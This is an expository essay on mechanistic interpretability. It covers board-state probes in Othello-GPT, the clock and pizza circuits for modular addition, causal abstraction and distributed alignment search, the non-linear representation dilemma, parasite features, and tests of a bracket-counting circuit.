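Othello is a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Yetman reports that Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT model on millions of games written as lists of moves, such as "A4, E6, B3". The model was not given the rules or any picture of the board. At its best, 99.99% of its moves were legal. When they retrained it on data with a quarter of the game tree missing and tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, so it can't simply have memorised games.

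One explanation is that the model keeps track of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, but only nonlinear probes succeeded. In a follow-up, Neel Nanda and others changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", and linear probes worked.

The labels "mine/yours" and "black/white" are equivalent for anyone who knows whose turn it is. But turns normally alternate, so a disc that is "mine" on one move is "yours" on the next, even if it stays black. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to compute the XOR of owner and turn, which a linear probe can't do. The earlier linear probes probably failed because of the choice of labels, not because the model lacked a simple encoding of the board.

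The follow-up then tested whether the model uses this code. The researchers changed one square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a vector to the residual stream, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. This is good evidence for all three claims, because the edit made the model misrepresent the board, and the model then made the mistakes one would expect.

They also found that the model doesn't always depend on the board state. Late in a game, it often computes its next move before it computes the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. So a state can represent the board and still play little part in some moves. The edits also don't show how the model works out which discs have flipped. Explaining that would require an account of the steps between the moves and the board.

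### Adding on a clock

Researchers have described those steps in much more detail for modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number P. On a clock face, P is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113 and found that it adds angles.

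The network first turns each number t into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wt) and sin(wt). Here w = 2πk/P, and the whole number k sets how far the point moves around the circle when t increases by 1. With P = 12 and k = 1, it moves 30°, so 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, or (−1, 0).

The network then combines the two points using the addition formulas from trigonometry:

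cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 8 and 6, the cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60°, which stands for 2. The network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder, because 420° and 60° are the same point.

Finally, it scores every possible answer c:

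cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The answer 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the best wrong answers would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to distinguish reliably. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2, because numbers that are close together on one circle are far apart on others.

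#### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues first looked for repeating patterns. They found that the network's initial vectors for the numbers consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and that later parts of the network use five of them. The sixth is an example of information that can be decoded but apparently isn't used.

They then examined the matrix that turns the MLP activations into logits. It depends almost entirely on ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each circle. Along these directions, the activations closely follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which account for 93% to 98% of the variance. This is better evidence than a probe would provide, because the directions come from the network's own weights. Harding needs probes to stand in for the way later layers read a state, but here researchers can observe that directly.

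Most single neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

The ablations test whether the network uses these states. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the MLP activations along the ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed only that part, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

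Networks trained on this task "grok": they memorise the training examples early on, then much later, quite suddenly, start getting new ones right. Nanda and colleagues also used the interpretation to study this change, measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them. They found that the circuit had been forming gradually for thousands of training steps before the jump, which accuracy alone couldn't show.

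### The pizza algorithm

A different network can get the same answers without adding the angles in this way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on modular addition with P = 59. A standard transformer learned the algorithm above, which they call the clock, but one with constant attention weights learned a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

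Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on circles. The pizza network then takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line. The table shows the result of combining the inputs in each algorithm, using a 12-hour clock with one circle.

| Sum | Clock: point for a + b | Pizza: average of the two points | Distance of average from centre |
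|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (−0.75, −0.43) | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 = 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.43, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | (0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The clock's state depends only on the sum, but the pizza's also depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, the average is at the centre and contains no information about the sum. The final scores show the same difference:

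clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When P is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get low scores. The pizza network compensates by using several circles, since pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. It was right 32.8% of the time with only its strongest circle and 91.4% of the time with three.

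#### Telling them apart

Both trained networks solve the task, so Zhong and colleagues needed to test more than whether the answers were right. In one test, they checked whether the logit of the right answer depends on a − b. They divided the logit's typical spread among pairs with the same difference by its spread across all pairs. A low ratio means that the logit depends strongly on the difference. The ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

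Another measure compares the effects of small changes to the two inputs. The pizza network uses only the inputs' average, so the same small change to either input has the same effect, whereas the clock network multiplies their coordinates. The similarity of the effects was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

They also compared the two formulas with the pizza network's logits, using one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, but the clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who had considered only the clock formula might have taken 75% as decent support for it.

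A probe could also be misleading. After its MLP, the pizza network has the cosine and sine of w(a + b), multiplied by the factor that depends on a − b. A probe trained to find the sum would probably do well on both networks, even though they reach that state by different steps.

Zhong and colleagues also found three extra circles in the pizza network's initial vectors that would help with nearly opposite pairs. These circles hardly affect its predictions and may be left over from earlier in training. Other networks ran several imperfect pizzas at once, or placed the numbers on lines and more complicated curves instead of circles.

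### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives a way to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups.

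This is exact only when the modulus has suitable factors, and a prime such as 59 has none. McCracken and colleagues think the networks use approximate groups instead. For example, a neuron whose activation follows cos(2π × 11a/66) has the value 1 at every multiple of 6. If we change 66 to the prime 67, the values at 0, 6 and 12 are 1, 0.996 and 0.98, so these inputs are still nearly equivalent. Each neuron favours a group of possible answers, and the right answer is where the groups from different frequencies overlap.

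The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs with trained initial vectors, for both prime and composite moduli.

They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. The comparison fairly describes what the networks share, but it is less useful for predicting what a particular network will do, because it leaves out the factor that makes nearly opposite pairs difficult for the pizza. Whether the two networks run "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how closely their intermediate states have to match that algorithm. Researchers can't make the match as loose as they like, because looser rules for mapping a system onto an algorithm may let too many states count as representations,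 as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) warn in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

Two studies extend the clock to new cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds periodic features and the same trigonometric formulas in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies multiplication. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply used every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition.

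The mess came from the way they had arranged the numbers. With P = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, if we keep only remainders:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6, we add their powers, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up the number for 5, which is 5. This is correct because 12 leaves a remainder of 5. Multiplication has become addition on a clock with six positions. When the researchers analysed the network with the numbers in this order, its initial vectors used only a few frequencies and its neurons fell into clear groups. The network already had this simple algorithm, but it wasn't visible until the researchers used the right variables.

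### When there is no tidy algorithm

Language models seem to use more than one procedure for ordinary arithmetic. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combines the two routes that Ameisen and colleagues traced, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the answer to such a range, the last digit identifies it as 95. The model's arithmetic looks like a collection of overlapping rules, each of which favours some answers over others.

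A list of such rules arguably doesn't explain how the model adds, because a good explanation usually covers many situations at once. Yetman gives the example of a squirrel that can reach a bird feeder from many starting points. Saying that the squirrel has a goal and a sense of where things are explains all of its routes together, whereas a description of its nerves and muscles would be different for each route. A long list of rules may be closer to the description of nerves and muscles. At the extreme, it becomes a lookup table, like a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and doesn't give 13 × 12.

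If the model does use a collection of rules, however, a neat account of how it adds would be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks' internal explanations may be "bags of faulty heuristics", though they doubt that all of these will be interesting as explanations of how networks generalise.

Whether an explanation is good depends largely on the question it answers, as Yetman shows with a finding about BERT by McCoy and colleagues. When BERT was tested on whether a second sentence follows from a first, it tended to output "yes" if the second used only words from the first. By that rule, "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". The rule is a good explanation of why BERT does well on common tests, where the rule usually gives the right answer. It also explains why BERT fails on tests designed to make the rule give wrong answers, and so why its high scores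 are poor evidence that it understands language.

The stronger view seems to be that a list of rules can be an explanation if each rule covers many cases and the list includes how the rules combine. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 pairs of last digits, so even a list with one rule for each pair is far shorter than a table of answers. The multiplication example is a reason to keep looking for a simpler explanation, since a network can seem to lack one only because researchers have chosen the wrong variables.

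A list that includes how the rules combine also predicts particular mistakes. If only the last-digit route fails, the answer should be close but end in the wrong digit, like the 98 the model gave when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed that route. If only the size estimate is wrong, the answer to 36 + 59 should still end in 5, so the model should give 85 or 105 more often than 94 or 96.

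## When a network can be said to run a stated algorithm

Predicting that a model will answer 85 or 105 rather than 94 treats the model as if it followed certain steps. To claim that a network really runs an algorithm, a researcher has to say which activations correspond to each of the algorithm's variables. She then has to show that the network and the algorithm still agree when she changes those activations and makes the corresponding changes to the variables. Matching answers aren't enough, because the clock and pizza algorithms give the same answers by different steps.

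Causal abstraction is the main theory of what this agreement should be. It treats the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. Running the network and then translating its state has to give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues write this as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

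L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention, such as overwriting an activation. τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm. Because the equation includes interventions, the algorithm has to predict what happens even in states that no ordinary input produces. Without them, its variables would only have to track the network's states on ordinary inputs, which a set of accurate probes could do.

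*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own non-overlapping group of neurons and a rule for reading the variable's value from that group. Some neurons may belong to no group. Even this doesn't guarantee a useful explanation because, as Sun and Toneva remark, any circuit matches itself perfectly.

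### Comparing two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" otherwise. Two diamonds and two smiley faces get a "yes", and so do a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. A diamond with a square and two smiley faces get a "no".

The obvious algorithm has three variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

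Geiger and colleagues wrote down a small network that runs this algorithm. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and its first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. So the sum a = h₁ + h₂ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and b = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output combines them with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

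y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

To translate, we set B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 if y is 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. The negative weights are essential because with +0.99 instead, y would be 1.98 when neither pair matches, and the network would wrongly output "no".

For an interchange intervention, we run the network on a base input and a source input, then rerun the base with h₁ and h₂ copied from the source:

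| Run | Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

In the algorithm, the same swap changes B₁ from 1 to 0. B₂ is already 0, so the two are now equal and the answer is "yes". The network also outputs "yes", although it output "no" for both original inputs. Its output depends only on a and b and is correct for all four combinations of their values, so every swap of this kind passes.

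### Looking for an algorithm in a trained network

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the equality task, they couldn't find separate groups of neurons for the two comparisons. They did find a separate variable for each comparison after rotating the activation space, which replaces the neurons with new coordinates that each combine the activations of many neurons.

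An alignment map is a function that turns activations into new coordinates. It has to be invertible so that researchers can swap some of the new coordinates between two runs and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation to use as the alignment map. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates that should hold one of the algorithm's variables. She then takes many pairs of inputs and works out what the algorithm would output if she swapped the variable's value between them. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until swapping those coordinates makes the network give the same outputs as the algorithm.

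If the variable has one coordinate, the swap takes place along a single direction v of length 1:

patched activation = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

The researcher then tests the rotation on new pairs and reports the IIA, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used DAS on the indirect object task. Their algorithm first works out whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. They looked for a representation of the repeated name's position in GPT-2 small at the last word of the sentence. A single direction had an IIA of about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output, and 69% in the stream leaving the layer. No individual head in the layer scored above about 0%, so the position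 seems to be spread across several heads. Leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10 reduced the IIA most, which fits Wang and colleagues' account of the S-inhibition heads.

An IIA of 100% means that the algorithm predicted the network's output on every swap in the test. The score doesn't cover other inputs, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) makes this explicit by defining causal abstraction relative to a dataset of input pairs. It also helps to know the score from guessing, which is about 50% on a yes-or-no task such as equality.

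When IIA is lower, it can be unclear which algorithm the network runs. Suppose a network solves the equality task but treats one mismatched pair as a match. Strictly speaking, it runs an algorithm with that exception built in. Geiger and colleagues think the algorithm without the exception can still be the better explanation because it is simpler. It also lets us say that the network misrepresented the pair, whereas under the algorithm with the exception, the network's answer is correct.

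### From rocks to language models

Philosophers have long worried that rules for translating physical states into computations are too easy to find. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple computer that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A. A rock changes slightly from one second to the next, so if we label its first and third physical states "A" and its second "B", the rock has gone through A, B, A too. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. If they were right, saying that a brain or a network runs an algorithm would tell us nothing about it.

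*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the trick depends on choosing the labels afterwards. The labels don't specify what the rock would have done if it had started in another state. David Chalmers therefore divides the states of a computation into several components. He requires each component to correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts to affect one another as the components do. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, and the parts of the equality network pass this test in the swap.

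Many philosophers expected such requirements to solve the problem. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proved in 2025 that they don't if researchers may use any invertible alignment map. Take any algorithm for a task and any network that meets these assumptions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
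- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

By the theorem, some alignment map then makes the network agree with the algorithm under every interchange intervention, including combinations. Most of the assumptions are mild. For example, transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one if we ignore rounding.

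The match is uninformative because the map can compute the algorithm's variable even if the network doesn't. Since different inputs always produce different activations, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, compute the variable, and put its value in one coordinate. When a researcher replaces that coordinate with its value from another input, the inverse map converts the altered coordinates back into activations. Some activations would make the rest of the network produce the output that the algorithm would give, and the inverse map can be constructed to return those.

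For example, an algorithm for the equality task could work out the answer, reverse it if the first object is a diamond, and then undo the reversal. No one would propose this as an account of how a network works, but the theorem provides a map for it. If the maps are unrestricted, a perfect match is therefore no evidence for one algorithm over another.

#### Matching networks that can't do the task

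The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments in the same paper also include networks that don't. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for the indirect object task. The algorithm's one variable records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, which determines the answer. The alignment map was a small invertible neural network.

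With this kind of map, IIA reached 100% in language models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout training. The two smallest models never learned the task, but they matched the algorithm perfectly before training and somewhat less well afterwards.

The maps presumably did what the models couldn't. An untrained model's activations still depend on which names are in the sentence, so a map can learn to recognise the pattern and produce activations that lead to the right name. However, the maps depended on names they had seen, and IIA was low when the training and test names were different.

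The choice of map also affected conclusions about a network that had learned the equality task. IIA fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, which would suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons available there, but the drop disappeared with nonlinear maps. IIA for one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the maps were too small. So training may not find a perfect map, even though the theorem guarantees that one exists.

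### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest repair is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations that DAS learns. A rotation can't compute an answer that requires nonlinear steps, so the theorem's construction no longer works. Linear maps also suit transformers, because their components typically begin by multiplying their input by a matrix and can therefore easily read information that lies along a direction. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with a linear map roughly followed the model's task performance during training.

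Linear maps may miss variables that a network uses. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can learn "onion" representations, where a vector's direction identifies a symbol and its length gives the symbol's position. A linear search could fail on such a network and lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the variable isn't there. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a clear case of this in a pretrained language model, although some features in these models need more than one dimension.

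A linear map can also find a variable where there arguably isn't one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The signal passes through h₃. The unit h₁ also contains x but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant because it is 0 on every input.

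Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from x = 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. If we instead swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the difference in h₁ between the two inputs changes h₂ from 0 to 2 when we swap along this direction. A researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that the network stores x along this direction.

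#### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues think this happens in real models. They used DAS on GPT-2 small to look for the position of the repeated name in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task. They also looked in the residual stream, and recorded how much each patch reduced the logit difference and how often it changed the model's answer:

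| Patched activations | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but replacing its activations along just one direction removed nearly half the logit difference. Most of that effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output. The MLP has many such disconnected directions because its 3,072 neurons write only 768 numbers to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues still regard the direction in the residual stream as a genuine representation of the position, so they don't conclude that DAS is useless.

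Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion". Activations vary naturally in many directions, some of which don't affect the output, so a direction the network uses may well have a disconnected part. To show the test is too strict, they apply it to h₃ in the toy network. The disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, −0.4, 0.8), because changes in that direction leave 2h₂ + h₃ the same. Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even the obviously correct direction seems to fail the test.

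That calculation is less damaging than it looks. The effect shrinks because the remaining vector has a length of about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. If we stretch the vector to length 1, the patch gives 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss even larger. The remainder of the "illusory" direction points the same way, so it also gives 5 at that length. The test therefore can't tell the two directions apart in a network with a single output, but this is little evidence of how well it works on a larger network.

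Wu and colleagues make a stronger point about the GPT-2 experiment, where they reproduced the IIA of about 4% in the MLP and take it as a sign that DAS found nothing there. The logit difference can drop without changing any answers. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model still chooses the same name. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to an answer, so a component that consistently removes half the logit difference matters. Both points seem right. The direction has a real effect, but a researcher who required a high IIA wouldn't have taken it for the name's position.

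They also disagree about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair may only make the model return the answer from the source prompt, and they recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

The disagreement may be narrower than the titles suggest, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote the reply and later became a co-author of the original paper's conference version. Makelov and colleagues also accept that the labels in their toy network are partly arbitrary, because rotating its hidden layer lets the "illusory" direction take the role of h₃. They argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, which makes the distinction harder to dismiss.

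#### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), including the four researchers who proved the theorem, show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can connect two unrelated directions that are both active in ordinary use. They tested Pythia-1B with a deliberately absurd algorithm that uses a singular verb if the subject is masculine and a plural verb if it is feminine. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" takes "is", and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are".

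In English, a verb's number doesn't depend on the subject's gender, and it shouldn't in a competent language model either. But the model has a direction that separates men from women and another that makes plural verbs more likely. Suppose the first coordinate, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The second, n, is −1 for both, and the verb becomes plural if n rises above 0. We can choose a linear map whose two variables are g and n − g. If we then change g from −1 to 1 while holding n − g fixed, n also rises from −1 to 1, so the verb becomes plural because of the map we chose.

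Sutter and colleagues found such a map in practice by adding a small linear step to the usual rotation. They also prove that a linear map of this kind exists if the two directions exist and the inputs form tight enough groups along the first. Under stricter conditions, a rotation alone is enough.

Even a plausible algorithm can have the same problem as the rule about gender. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. In the MIB benchmark, this carry is a variable to look for in Llama 3.1 8B. If we patch in "no carry" from 18 + 11 while the model adds 27 and 64, it should answer 81 instead of 91. The slightly more flexible maps could produce this result, though rotations couldn't. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that their map used, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing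 two random dimensions. They could also use the same information about carrying to change the answer by amounts other than 10.

The small drop doesn't prove that the model ignores these dimensions, because later components may compensate. The model might also represent the carry nonlinearly somewhere else. Another warning sign is that, for both the carry and the gender rule, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. In the ordinary case of a verb agreeing in number with its subject, the two directions could line up. Comparing the directions is useful, but Sutter and colleagues don't define in general when two directions are "causally unrelated", so calling a feature a parasite still takes some judgement.

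### Limiting the complexity of the map

Researchers could prefer the simplest map that reaches a high IIA instead of banning nonlinear maps. This would allow onion representations while ruling out maps that carry out the algorithm themselves. The results on the largest Pythia model give this some support. Early in training, only complex maps matched the algorithm well, but maps with one or two layers eventually reached a perfect IIA. It therefore seems more informative to compare a trained network with an untrained copy than to report the trained network's IIA alone.

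It is hard to decide how much complexity a gain in IIA justifies. If a linear map scores 85% and a two-layer map scores 98%, the better score could mean that the network encodes the variable nonlinearly or that the second map has begun to solve the task itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is named after this problem. Researchers who used probes argued about the same problem for years and never agreed on a principled limit to a probe's complexity.

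A strict limit wouldn't exclude every spurious match either, because the maps that found parasite features added only a two-by-two matrix to an ordinary rotation.

### Requiring the match to hold on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some alignment map makes the two match, however complicated the map is. Such a map lets researchers control the network and answer every what-if question that the algorithm raises. But Geiger and colleagues think some true claims of this kind explain little.

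Geiger and colleagues give the example of a second circuit for the equality task. It works out whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but we can recover that value, because the second pair matches exactly when the first-pair result and the final answer agree. With a suitable nonlinear map, this circuit therefore counts as running the three-step algorithm. However, to set "the first pair matches" to 1, a researcher has to fix one variable and also rewire the final step so that it ignores the first pair. Many people would say the circuit doesn't really work by comparing two pairs, and Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

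Geiger and colleagues think researchers almost never want to explain only the inputs they have already tested. Researchers also want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, and a task such as "compare two pairs" has no fixed list of examples. A child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with up and down arrows, provided she can tell the arrows apart. An algorithm explains more when the network can handle new inputs using the same variables. This is more likely if the map picks out states the network relies on, and less likely if the map is a huge lookup table. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on altered versions of a task. In one example, the task is to decide whether a price lies between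 two numbers, and the altered version changes the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

This seems the most sensible of the proposed constraints, because it tests for something people want from an explanation. It also explains why some maps failed on new names. The theorem doesn't establish whether a map will work on inputs that weren't used to build it.

New inputs of the same type are too easy a test. The nonlinear maps in the Pythia experiments did well on held-out sentences that used familiar names, and the parasite features also worked on held-out examples. Unfamiliar inputs are a harder test, but a failure can be ambiguous because the network may handle those inputs in a different way. If so, the algorithm has a limited range but may still be right about the original inputs.

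Even the hand-built equality network has such a limit. It passes every swap when its inputs are 0 or 1, but it can fail on other inputs. If the first pair is 1 and 0 and the second is 0.001 and 0, neither pair matches, so the algorithm outputs "yes". But y is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, so the network outputs "no". It goes wrong whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. Someone can predict these errors from the weights but not from the three-step algorithm.

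## How a proposed explanation is tested

One way to test an explanation is to look for errors that it fails to predict, like those of the equality network. This works only if the explanation is specific enough to be wrong. For example, "this head averages a bracket signal over the text so far" is easier to test than "this head deals with brackets", which fits almost any result. If the more specific explanation is right, the model should fail on certain inputs, swapping certain activations should not hurt its performance, and a copy built from the description should behave like the original.

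### Predicting new mistakes

The bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues chooses between `]` and `]]`. In simplified form, it has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One head averages an open-bracket signal over the text so far, and a later head raises the logit of `]]` if this average, the "depth", is above a threshold.

The threshold comes from an attention sink, an extra learned score that competes with the tokens for attention. If the sink's score is 10, a single competing token gets about 2% of the attention when its score is 6 and about 98% when its score is 14. A modest change in depth can therefore switch the head from nearly off to nearly on.

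Suppose each open bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.05:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Depth | Circuit's ending | Right ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 25 | 0.04 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 30 | 0.067 | `]]` | `]` |

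The short flat list and the long nested list have the same depth, so no threshold could separate them. When Gao and colleagues lengthened a nested list towards 70 elements in the full model, the depth channel's activation and the probability of the right ending fell together.

The full model makes mistakes on long nested lists and after stray brackets, and these rule out different rival explanations. If the model only counted open brackets, it would make mistakes after stray brackets but not on longer lists. It would make neither mistake if it kept track of which brackets belong to the current list. The proposed explanation also predicts a mistake on lists such as `[7, [5, 3], 11`, where the inner list has already closed. If closing brackets play no part, the model should tend to end this list with `]]`, because two brackets have opened.

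Correct predictions support the main steps of an explanation but do not show that it is complete. Gao and colleagues merged some redundant nodes by hand, and their description leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges between them.

They also checked whether an explanation of a sparse model can help explain an ordinary dense one. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which convert activations between the two models. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark so that a double-quoted string looked single-quoted, then used a bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, affecting whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

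New inputs can also show that an explanation is wrong. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, the replication of this work, found that many pruned circuits failed on the same-gender sentences, and it suggests looking for equally clear failures in attribution graphs. It also reports a check that needs no new inputs, which lists the 20 or so nodes whose removal did the most damage and counts how many were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes had no obvious meaning and may only keep activations in their usual range, so the paper doesn't rely on this measure.

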